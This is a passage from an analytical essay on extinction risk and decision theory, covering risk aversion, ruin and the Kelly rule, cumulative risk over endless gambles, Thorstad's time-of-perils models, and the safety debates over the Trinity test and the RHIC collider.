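Wilkinson also states a version of the theorem for a broad class of cautious people who maximise expected utility. This seems too general because, according to Whelan, the economist Stephen Ross had found that such results need a limit on how bad losses can be. Without one, the worst results of a longer series can become so bad that they matter more even as they become less likely.

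Wilkinson's most important exception is for rare, high-stakes decisions, such as Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons against Japan, or the philanthropist Katharine McCormick's decision whether to fund research on the contraceptive pill. However many smaller decisions follow, risk aversion can still change the answer if the stakes are high enough, so a theory of risk aversion matters a great deal even if it affects only these cases.

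Extinction is a more extreme exception than any of these. Wilkinson's theorem about a single choice followed by many others assumes that the later choices will take place however the first turns out. If the first causes extinction, nobody will make them. So neither Thoma's argument against risk aversion nor the long-run defence of expected utility applies to such a gamble. Repetition can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is over independence. When the probability of extinction is very small, that disagreement matters much less than how bad extinction would be and how well anyone can estimate its probability. With r(x) = x², risk aversion changes the limit only by a factor of two.

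### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Risk weighting can matter much more when probabilities are larger, and it does not always favour survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future might contain vast amounts of happiness or of misery. Efforts to prevent extinction make both futures more likely, even if people also try to improve the quality of life. If a long miserable future is worse than extinction, someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer extinction.

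Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* introduces the argument with a choice between two bird reserves. The first offers ten new species for certain, and the second offers a 60% chance of twenty and a 40% chance of none. The second has the higher expected number, twelve, but many people choose the first. The article then simplifies humanity's future to three possibilities: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives or a trillion miserable ones.

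As an illustration, let extinction have a utility of 0, the happy future 1 and the miserable future −1. If humanity survives, suppose the happy future has a 60% chance and the miserable one 40%. The expected utility of survival is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so survival is better than extinction. With r(x) = x², the result is:

−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

Extinction now ranks higher. The same risk function only halved the acceptable risk of extinction in the earlier calculation, but it reverses the answer here because the probabilities are large.

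The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the happy future has an 80% chance, survival is worth 0.28, which is better than extinction. With this risk function and these utilities, extinction looks better only if the chance of a miserable future is above about 29%. A moderately risk-averse person can still want humanity to survive if they think a miserable future is unlikely, or that it would be less bad than the happy one would be good.

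A bolder version of the argument is meant to apply even to people who are not risk averse. On this view, anyone whose choice affects many others should consider those people's attitudes to risk and give more weight to the cautious ones. Critics reply that there may be no duty to consider other people's attitudes to risk. They also point out that which people will exist in the future depends on the choice, so it is unclear whose attitudes should count. Some of them argue that nobody should hasten extinction even if strong risk aversion is justified.

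Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject either its assumptions about what makes a future valuable or consequentialism. Consequentialism is the view that only an act's results determine whether it is right. He remains undecided. Someone who rejects consequentialism can hold that killing people is wrong even when it would prevent a worse outcome, and so oppose hastening extinction whatever the risk function.

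## What changes when losing ends all later play?

Over a hundred of Samuelson's coin tosses, a net loss is very unlikely because each win pays for two losses, and more tosses would make it even less likely. Suppose instead that each of a hundred gambles carries an independent 1% risk of human extinction. The chance that one of them causes extinction is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and more gambles would raise it. Earlier gains can't make up for extinction, and there would be no later gains.

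Extinction is an extreme case of ruin, a loss that makes further gambles impossible. Investors, insurers and gamblers face milder forms of ruin and have developed rules to deal with it.

### Rules for avoiding ruin

In 1952, the economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule for investors, which Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. An investor decides what level of wealth would be a disaster, considers only portfolios with an expected result at or above that level, and picks the one least likely to end below it. Suppose a loss of more than 5% would be a disaster. One portfolio has an expected gain of 4% with a standard deviation of 3%, and another has an expected gain of 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of disaster is about 0.1% for the first and 10%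 for the second, so the investor picks the first.

Chiu and colleagues found that dropping the condition on the expected result, as people often do to simplify the problem, can lead to heavy gambling with borrowed money. For example, someone who has $50 and will be ruined without $100 has the best chance of avoiding ruin if they stake everything on one even bet.

If the disaster is extinction, safety-first means choosing whatever makes extinction least likely. It would permit a dangerous technology that removed a greater danger, but it would forbid ending poverty if doing so raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

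Insurance regulators tolerate much more risk. Under the European Union's Solvency II directive, an insurer must hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months, which the directive equates with ruin in no more than one case in 200. The binding article, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, uses a measure called value at risk, here the loss that has only a 0.5% chance of being exceeded within the year, and requires enough capital to cover it.

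An insurer that stayed exactly at this limit would have a 39% chance of ruin within a century. Regulators can accept that because they can step in when an insurer runs short of capital, and if it fails, its customers can move to one of the many others. If humanity ran the same yearly risk of extinction, it would have a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Value at risk also ignores the size of losses beyond the limit. An insurer whose only danger was a 1-in-300 yearly chance of losing everything would need no capital to cover it.

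### Why the Kelly rule never stakes everything

The Kelly rule gives the share of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet they can repeat. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. He calculated how fast a gambler's money grows over time. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he considered utility too general to help with the problems he was studying.

If a bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked and has a probability p of winning, the share to stake is:

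p − (1 − p)/b

A coin toss at Samuelson's odds pays $2 for each dollar staked, so the gambler should stake 1/2 − (1/2)/2, or a quarter of their money. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75, so one of each leaves them 12.5% richer. The table shows the results of other stakes over a hundred tosses, where the typical result assumes 50 wins and 50 losses.

| Share staked each time | Effect of one win and one loss | Typical wealth after 100 tosses | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
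|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.08 | 47 times the start | 131 times |
| 25% | × 1.125 | 361 times | About 130,000 times |
| 50% | × 1 | Unchanged | About 5 billion times |
| 100% | × 0 | Nothing | About 4 × 10^17 times |

Expected wealth is highest when the gambler bets everything on each toss, but only because of the 1-in-2^100 chance of winning every toss. If they lose even one toss, they end up with nothing.

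Kelly's formula comes from maximising the average logarithm of wealth. If f is the share staked, the quantity to maximise is:

p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

As f approaches 1, log(1 − f) falls without limit. If there is any chance of losing, staking everything therefore scores minus infinity, however large the prize.

Treating extinction as a wealth of zero gives the same result. A gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction scores minus infinity, so the rule forbids it whatever the benefits. But asteroids and volcanoes give every option, including doing nothing, some chance of extinction. Every option then scores minus infinity, so the rule ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction equal to a 50% chance. An extinction risk also can't be divided, whereas a gambler can avoid ruin by staking only part of their money.

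### Arguments from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Nassim Taleb and his co-authors explicitly treat ruin as infinitely bad. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Because extinction lasts forever, they consider its harm infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They call ruin an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it stops, however good its prospects were.

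They reserve this reasoning for harm that could spread everywhere. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident is local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because these can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss is hard to defend, because humanity would not otherwise last forever. The future that extinction destroys may be vast, but it is finite. And if every probability above zero counts, banning the crops could also be infinitely bad, since there is a tiny chance that a ban would lead to famine, war and extinction. Taleb and his co-authors treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That is a de minimis threshold, and it has the same problems as other thresholds.

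When losses are finite, expected utility theory limits how much people should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that this limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. For example, if a catastrophe would reduce utility to zero, removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is worth at most 0.1% of total utility. This limit can still allow very large sacrifices. If total utility includes all later generations, 0.1% of it could be more than everything people alive today have.

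In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) object to the use of expected values themselves. They argue that an expected value averages over many copies of a decision maker, while a real person has only one life. They propose averaging the growth of wealth over time instead. The two averages agree if a process is "ergodic", but wealth that grows or shrinks by percentages is not ergodic.

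*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5% a round, while the utility of any individual who keeps playing eventually falls by about 5% a round. A coin toss that either raises a quantity by 50% or cuts it by 40% has this effect. The average of the two results is a 5% gain, but a win and a loss together multiply the quantity by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a fall of about 5% a round. A shrinking minority of very lucky players keeps the average rising.

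Economists reply that maximising growth is only one of many attitudes to risk. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe asset. Under Peters's approach, the share in stocks should equal their expected return above that of the safe asset, divided by the square of their volatility. Expected utility theory also divides this share by γ, a measure of the investor's risk aversion, so the approaches agree only when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. If stocks are expected to return 6 percentage points more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule would borrow to put 150% of their wealth in stocks. An investor with a γ of 3 would put in 50%.

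The economists Samuelson and Robert Merton had already rejected the idea that the law of large numbers makes growth the right goal for everyone. Toda also complains that Peters's approach has produced few testable predictions, and he doubts that it can handle a simple case in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods of life.

Peters is right that a gamble with a huge expected gain can still lead to near-certain ruin, as the last row of the Kelly table shows. But expected utility theory can account for this by giving ruin a low enough utility. His argument also depends on many rounds of play, and *Menger 1934 revisited* accepts that time averages are useful in practice only if there is enough time. A single gamble with a 1% risk of extinction has no growth rate to observe.

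### When can humanity survive an endless series?

Humanity rarely faces exactly the same gamble twice. The first atomic bomb test, a new kind of collider and an engineered virus endanger people in different ways. But they belong to one series, because extinction in any of them would prevent all the later ones. Let p1 be the risk of extinction from the first gamble, p2 the risk from the second if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving them all is:

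(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

In a series that never ends, the chance of survival is above zero if and only if p1 + p2 + p3 + … has a finite total and no single risk is 100%. Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the total, so it falls to zero if the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than 1. The chance that any of those causes extinction is at most their sum, which leaves some chance of surviving them all.

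If people keep taking a constant risk of extinction forever, the risks add up without limit and extinction becomes certain, whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion each time. The table compares a constant 1% risk with two risks that shrink.

| Risks | Survive 10 gambles | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 | Survive all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, … | 97.1% | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0 |
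| 1%, 1/2%, 1/4%, 1/8%, … | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

When the risk halves each time, the total is 2%, and nearly all the danger comes from the first few gambles. In the middle row, the risks also shrink, but too slowly for the total to be finite. Even so, humanity would have to take about 10^30 gambles before its chance of survival fell to a half. The condition on the total is therefore exact for an endless series but may matter little for a realistic one. A million gambles at one in a billion each would carry a total risk of only 0.1%.

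The condition suggests setting a budget for total risk, which every gamble draws on. If the budget for all time is 1% and each gamble uses half of what is left, the first can carry a risk of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and the tenth about 1 in 100,000. Earlier generations get most of the budget under this scheme, and later ones have little reason to think it fair.

The harder problem is that people who survive a gamble will be tempted to allow themselves a new 1% budget, since the earlier risk is over. If every generation does this, there is effectively no budget. To keep to a single budget, people have to count past risks against it even though they did no harm, which goes against the usual advice to ignore what can no longer be changed.

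### Does accepting one risk mean accepting them all?

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for refusing every gamble that risks extinction. If taking such a risk is reasonable once, it will be reasonable again, and people will keep taking it until extinction happens. Since it is unreasonable to accept near-certain extinction, it was unreasonable to accept the first risk. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because people can keep postponing the date. The post compares humanity to someone who plays Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round, with about a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving.

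The argument assumes that each gamble will be as dangerous as the last and as well justified. If each risk is instead half the one before, a person can accept every gamble in the series and still have a 98% chance of surviving them all. The benefits can change too. A society might accept a risk to cure most diseases and then refuse an equal risk to cure the few that remain.

The argument also fails if the gamble can end the series. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, forever. A new technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction at once, but removes all later risk if it works. Using it gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with zero without it. Over one century, the technology lowers the chance of survival from 99% to 90%. It improves the chance only over periods longer than about 1,050 years.

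A commenter on the post makes this point about AI, arguing that success could bring lasting safety, after which humanity would run no more such risks. The post itself allows exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

The argument still has some force against anyone who judges each gamble separately by a fixed limit, because the permitted risks add up to near-certain extinction if such opportunities keep arising. To avoid this, people who want to accept a gamble need evidence that later risks will be smaller or that this gamble will end the series. Their assurance that it will be the last is not enough, because they could easily say the same about every gamble.

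### One in six, and then what?

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk never changed, the chance of surviving n centuries would be:

(5/6)^n

If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 1 in 6 per century, the same odds as in Russian roulette, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving a hundred. Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century, so nearly all the danger comes from human activity. If people could eliminate the human-caused risk, humanity could expect to survive for about 10,000 more centuries, compared with five at the current risk.

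Ord hopes that humanity will become safer as it matures. He treats humanity as a single, still very young agent that can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage before maturity a "time of perils", when a civilisation has great power but not yet the wisdom to use it safely.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what follows if this stage doesn't end. He uses a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, so the expected value of the future is:

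V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks, the gain is fv, whatever the value of r. Surviving this century secures its value and the future beyond it, together worth v/r. The reduction raises the chance of surviving by fr, and multiplying the two gives fv. The gain doesn't depend on r because a higher risk leaves more room for improvement but a shorter expected future to protect. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half of one century's value, and so is halving a 2% risk.

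If people instead reduce the risk by a fixed amount, the reduction is less valuable when the continuing risk is high. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the continuing risk is 0.2%, but only half a year if it is 20%. The expected loss from a one-time gamble also depends heavily on unrelated continuing risks. In this model, an extra 1% risk of extinction this century is equivalent to losing ten centuries if the continuing risk is 0.1%, but only five years if it is 20%.

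Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows how much a time of perils would change the result. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level s for ever. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second term is the value of reaching the safe period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then 0.1%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) The figure falls to 2.8 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

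Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to spend heavily on improving those odds. The second has about 1 chance in 10^35 of surviving the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the danger will pass soon. Future technology will probably be more powerful than today's, and Ord gives few details of how humanity will acquire the virtues it needs or how far they would lower the risk. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but probably not from hostile AI or an engineered disease, which could travel there too. These are good reasons not to assume the danger will pass, though they don't show that it will continue. The model also counts only additional centuries. Anyone who thinks that killing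 eight billion people is wrong in itself has a reason to reduce the risk even if humanity's future will probably be short.

### Passing through danger quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely. They use the hazard rate δ, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time if humanity has survived so far. The chance of surviving for ever is:

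S∞ = exp(−∫ δ dt), taken from now to infinity

This is the continuous form of the condition on summed risks, since survival is possible only if the area under the curve of δ is finite. If each level of technology has its own hazard rate, faster progress along a fixed path reduces this area by shortening the time spent at each level. For example, spending 200 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1% leaves an 82% chance of survival, while spending 100 years there leaves a 90% chance. If progress stops at that level, the risk continues forever and catastrophe becomes certain.

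Faster progress doesn't help unless there is safety ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that wealth may provide it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. In their main model, the hazard rate is:

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety, and α and β measure how strongly A and x affect the risk. γ now measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The best policy gives humanity a positive chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1. In a simulation with γ at 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, the risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for ever. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

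The result depends on good policy and on safety measures keeping pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case in which faster growth in technology does not speed up the improvement of safety tools. If the tools multiply the hazard rate by 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, and technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

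Thorstad criticised an early draft by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption rather than technology as the main source of risk, and for assuming that societies would spend the right amount on safety. The new model addresses the first criticism by making the hazard rate depend on technology. It still assumes good policy, so Thorstad's worry that each country will leave others to pay for safety also applies to it.

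A one-shot gamble also resembles what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. If a decisive experiment has a 1% chance of causing extinction whenever people do it, doing it ten years sooner doesn't change that chance. If haste makes the experiment more dangerous, going faster lowers the chance of survival. Never doing the experiment avoids its risk altogether. Speed helps only if the experiment would end some other danger, or if a richer society would take more care over it.

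## What limits have been set for experiments that might harm the whole planet?

Physicists have had to decide several times whether to run an experiment that someone feared would destroy the world. They went ahead because they were convinced the disaster could not happen, and they rarely said how large a risk they would have accepted. The only limit linked to the first atomic bomb test appeared in a magazine fourteen years later, and a leading physicist on the project denied that it meant anything.

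### Three in a million

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough to start fusion, and the energy released kept the reaction going in the surrounding air, the fire could spread around the world. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, described what followed. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

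Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote a fuller analysis. Very hot air radiates energy, and most of that energy escapes because air is transparent. A fusion reaction can spread only if it supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Where they lacked data, the three physicists assumed the most dangerous plausible case, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

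The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees. But heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of material, while the test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report still ended by acknowledging that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable".

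The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that this report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, though people often treat it as the test's safety case. The physicists probably used similar reasoning before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but the blog's author knows of it only from a reference.

A famous limit comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Compton. According to the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation then showed that it was slightly less. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending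 humanity.

Bethe rejected the figure in 1976 and said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. In 2000, when the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Bethe instead attributed the mistake to Compton, suggesting that he had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, because he lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it.

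If so, Compton thought he could accept a risk of three in a million, but no known calculation supports the claim that the actual risk was just below that. The Konopinski report could not have produced such a figure, because it compares energy gains with energy losses and gives a safety margin of 1.6 rather than a probability. To convert that margin into a probability, the physicists would have needed to know how likely their assumptions were to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.6.

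Later calculations support Bethe's certainty. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported computer simulations by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. One modelled a 375-megaton explosion in air and assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than experiments suggested. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They also died out in a simulated explosion in a sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. In 1979 two Livermore scientists calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times their actual deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

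That later work could not help anyone decide in 1945. In October of that year, Teller wrote to a colleague that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog suggests he may have exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to make the new weapon sound safe. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern about exploding air and water "very well taken", but by 1991 he described the idea as absolute nonsense.

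A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret, and the public knew nothing about the question before the test. When the US Navy planned an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, objected in a letter that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly worried that a careless safety case would turn people against science. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, but nobody knows whether it changed anything.

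### Evidence from the Moon

The next dispute began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then almost ready at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet, but considered a strangelet disaster "not plausible" as well. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about the collider's safety then spread through the media. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

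A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another, and might keep growing until it had turned the Earth into a ball about a hundred metres in radius. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, and a collision would have to be able to create one with a negative charge. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone was enough to rule out the disaster.

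They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which include fast-moving iron nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its surface contains plenty of iron. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

The strength of this evidence depends on which natural collisions resemble those at RHIC, where gold nuclei collide. Suppose each RHIC collision has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet. The table gives the number of these strangelets that should have survived on the Moon, under fairly cautious assumptions about how many would break up in the lunar soil. "Gold" here includes other very heavy nuclei.

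| Collisions on the Moon treated as equivalent | Surviving strangelets expected on the Moon | Upper limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 10^22 × p | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at lower energy | 10^17 × p | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 × p | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 × p | None |

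In the third row, p can't be much above 1 in 2 × 10^16, because otherwise the Moon should have met at least one dangerous strangelet. RHIC planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years, and multiplying the two numbers limits the risk for the whole period to about 1 in 100,000. In the last row, the Moon has had no more relevant collisions than RHIC would produce, so its survival doesn't show that RHIC is safe. Busza and his colleagues took the first row most seriously, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and considered iron a good substitute for gold.

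Even if the assumptions are right, these limits are not certain. If p were exactly at the limit, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, so there would be a 37% chance of none. For 95% confidence, the limits would have to be three times as high.

### Evidence from exploding stars

The lunar argument has a more serious gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces flies off at high speed and will probably break up when it hits something else. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be left almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked for natural collisions that would also produce slow strangelets.

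Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that occasionally collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet made this way would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed a star, and then consume the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets increased that rate by half. From this, they calculated that p, the probability that one collision produces a dangerous strangelet, must be below 10^-19, which limits the total risk from ten years of RHIC to 2 in 100 million. If strangelets destroyed stars too slowly to cause a visible explosion, the limit would be a hundred times weaker.

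The argument from stars would fail if a strangelet lasted long enough to stop and start growing at RHIC but decayed during the millions of years before a star formed around it. The Moon argument doesn't have this weakness, because a strangelet at rest there would have as much time to grow as one at RHIC. For both arguments to fail, collisions would have to make strangelets only at low speed, and the strangelets would also have to be short-lived. Busza and colleagues considered this highly contrived, but admitted in their final version that no purely empirical limit was completely satisfactory.

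### What the authors took back

The first version of their review was more confident. It said that cosmic rays provided "ample reassurance" and that weaker limits than those in the table, including one of about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed these statements after Kent criticised them. They also tightened the limits by a factor of about ten, but said they were not trying to decide what upper limit would be acceptable. They now based their case for safety mainly on theory.

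This was a reasonable scientific correction, but it came too late to affect the decision. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based on the first version, and neither the authors nor Brookhaven asked the government to reconsider. RHIC had started up in 2000, and in October 2002 the laboratory's website was still directing readers to the first version. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Brookhaven later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment, and American law left the Department of Energy to judge whether the risk from its own experiment was acceptable.

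Much of the confusion came from treating a risk bound as an estimate. Suppose a manufacturer tests a new valve a thousand times without a failure. The tests make a failure rate well above one in a thousand unlikely, but they are equally consistent with a rate of one in a million or zero. Likewise, the RHIC limits show how large the risk could be without clearly conflicting with the evidence, and the true risk may be exactly zero. Compton's number, by contrast, was supposedly an estimate of the risk.

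A high bound on the risk can still be a reason for concern, even though the actual risk may be lower. Kent argues that if the bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. This seems right for an irreversible loss. A theoretical argument may provide further reassurance, but the probability that it is wrong can't simply be multiplied by the bound as if the two were independent, because an error in the theory could also undermine the bound.

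A bound on risk can easily mislead. Dar and his colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their upper limit, the collider would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, so the evidence was compatible with a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

### From 120 deaths to one in 10^15

Kent then asked whether a bound of 2 in 100 million would be low enough. It sounds tiny, and is comparable to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. But about six billion people were alive at the time:

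2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120 expected deaths

He argues that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. If society is risk averse, a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The bound of 1 in 100,000 derived from the Moon's survival allows up to 60,000 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. For expected deaths to be below one, the risk has to be under about 1.6 in 10 billion.

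Multiplying the probability by the world's population is a standard way to compare one permitted risk with another. Alvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN safety panel and co-wrote the supernova argument, called it "absurd". He would have been right if the 120 deaths had been a forecast, since nobody expected RHIC to kill anyone. But a critic who rejects the calculation as a comparison has to say what else makes a bound small enough.

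Kent's stricter limit is a yearly risk of 10^-15, which he gets by scaling a British radiation limit for solid nuclear waste disposal to the world's population. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk from rare natural events that could cause serious radiation injuries to stay below one in a million. Kent assumes that such an event would kill about five people. Scaling this to six billion people gives about 8 × 10^-16, which he rounds up.

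The calculation assumes that a society should accept no more expected deaths from a collider than from a waste site, that the difference between their benefits is small enough to ignore, and that deaths in a single catastrophe are no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Risk aversion would make the limit even stricter.

The weakest assumption is the five deaths. The board's rules protected the people most exposed to a site, who might number a few or a few hundred, and the one-in-a-million figure was the same for any size of group. If an event could kill 300 people, the same calculation would give a limit of 5 × 10^-14, sixty times looser than the limit for five. Extending HSE's criterion for industrial accidents gave a limit of about 10^-12. Kent's figure shows how inconsistent a society would be if it called the RHIC bounds reassuring while regulating nuclear waste so strictly,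 but it is hardly precise enough to serve as a limit.

He then adds future generations. Suppose that ten billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for a hundred years, and that humanity survives for the billion years the Earth has left. The number of future lives is:

10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^17

The estimated number of future lives is about ten million times the present population, so counting them lowers the limit from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year. Kent counts a future life as equal to a present one, partly because the radiation board promised future people at least the same protection. He leaves out settlement of other planets, which could make the number much larger.

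He grants that this calculation is crude, and the assumption of a billion years affects the result most. If humanity's risk of extinction stayed at Ord's one in six per century, its expected future would be only about five centuries. Future people would then outnumber present ones by about five to one, and the limit would fall only to about 2 × 10^-16. A limit of 10^-22 makes sense only if humanity is very likely to become much safer.

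### What about the benefits?

One objection is that Kent counts the harm a risk might do but ignores the benefits of taking it. He replies that the example of 120 deaths already takes the benefits into account, since people who know what RHIC is for would still refuse to kill 120 people for it. He accepts that a full cost-benefit analysis might permit a risk above 10^-15, but physicists would then have to argue that the risk is worth taking and could no longer call it negligible.

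Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, attempted an analysis of this kind in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and supposed that RHIC had a 1-in-10-million chance of causing it each year. The expected cost is then:

$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year

The collider would have to produce scientific benefits worth at least $60 million every year, on top of its building and running costs. The 1 in 10 million risk was an assumption made for the calculation, and the expected cost is proportional to it. That cost falls to $1.2 million at the supernova bound of 2 in a billion per year, and to 60 cents at Kent's 10^-15.

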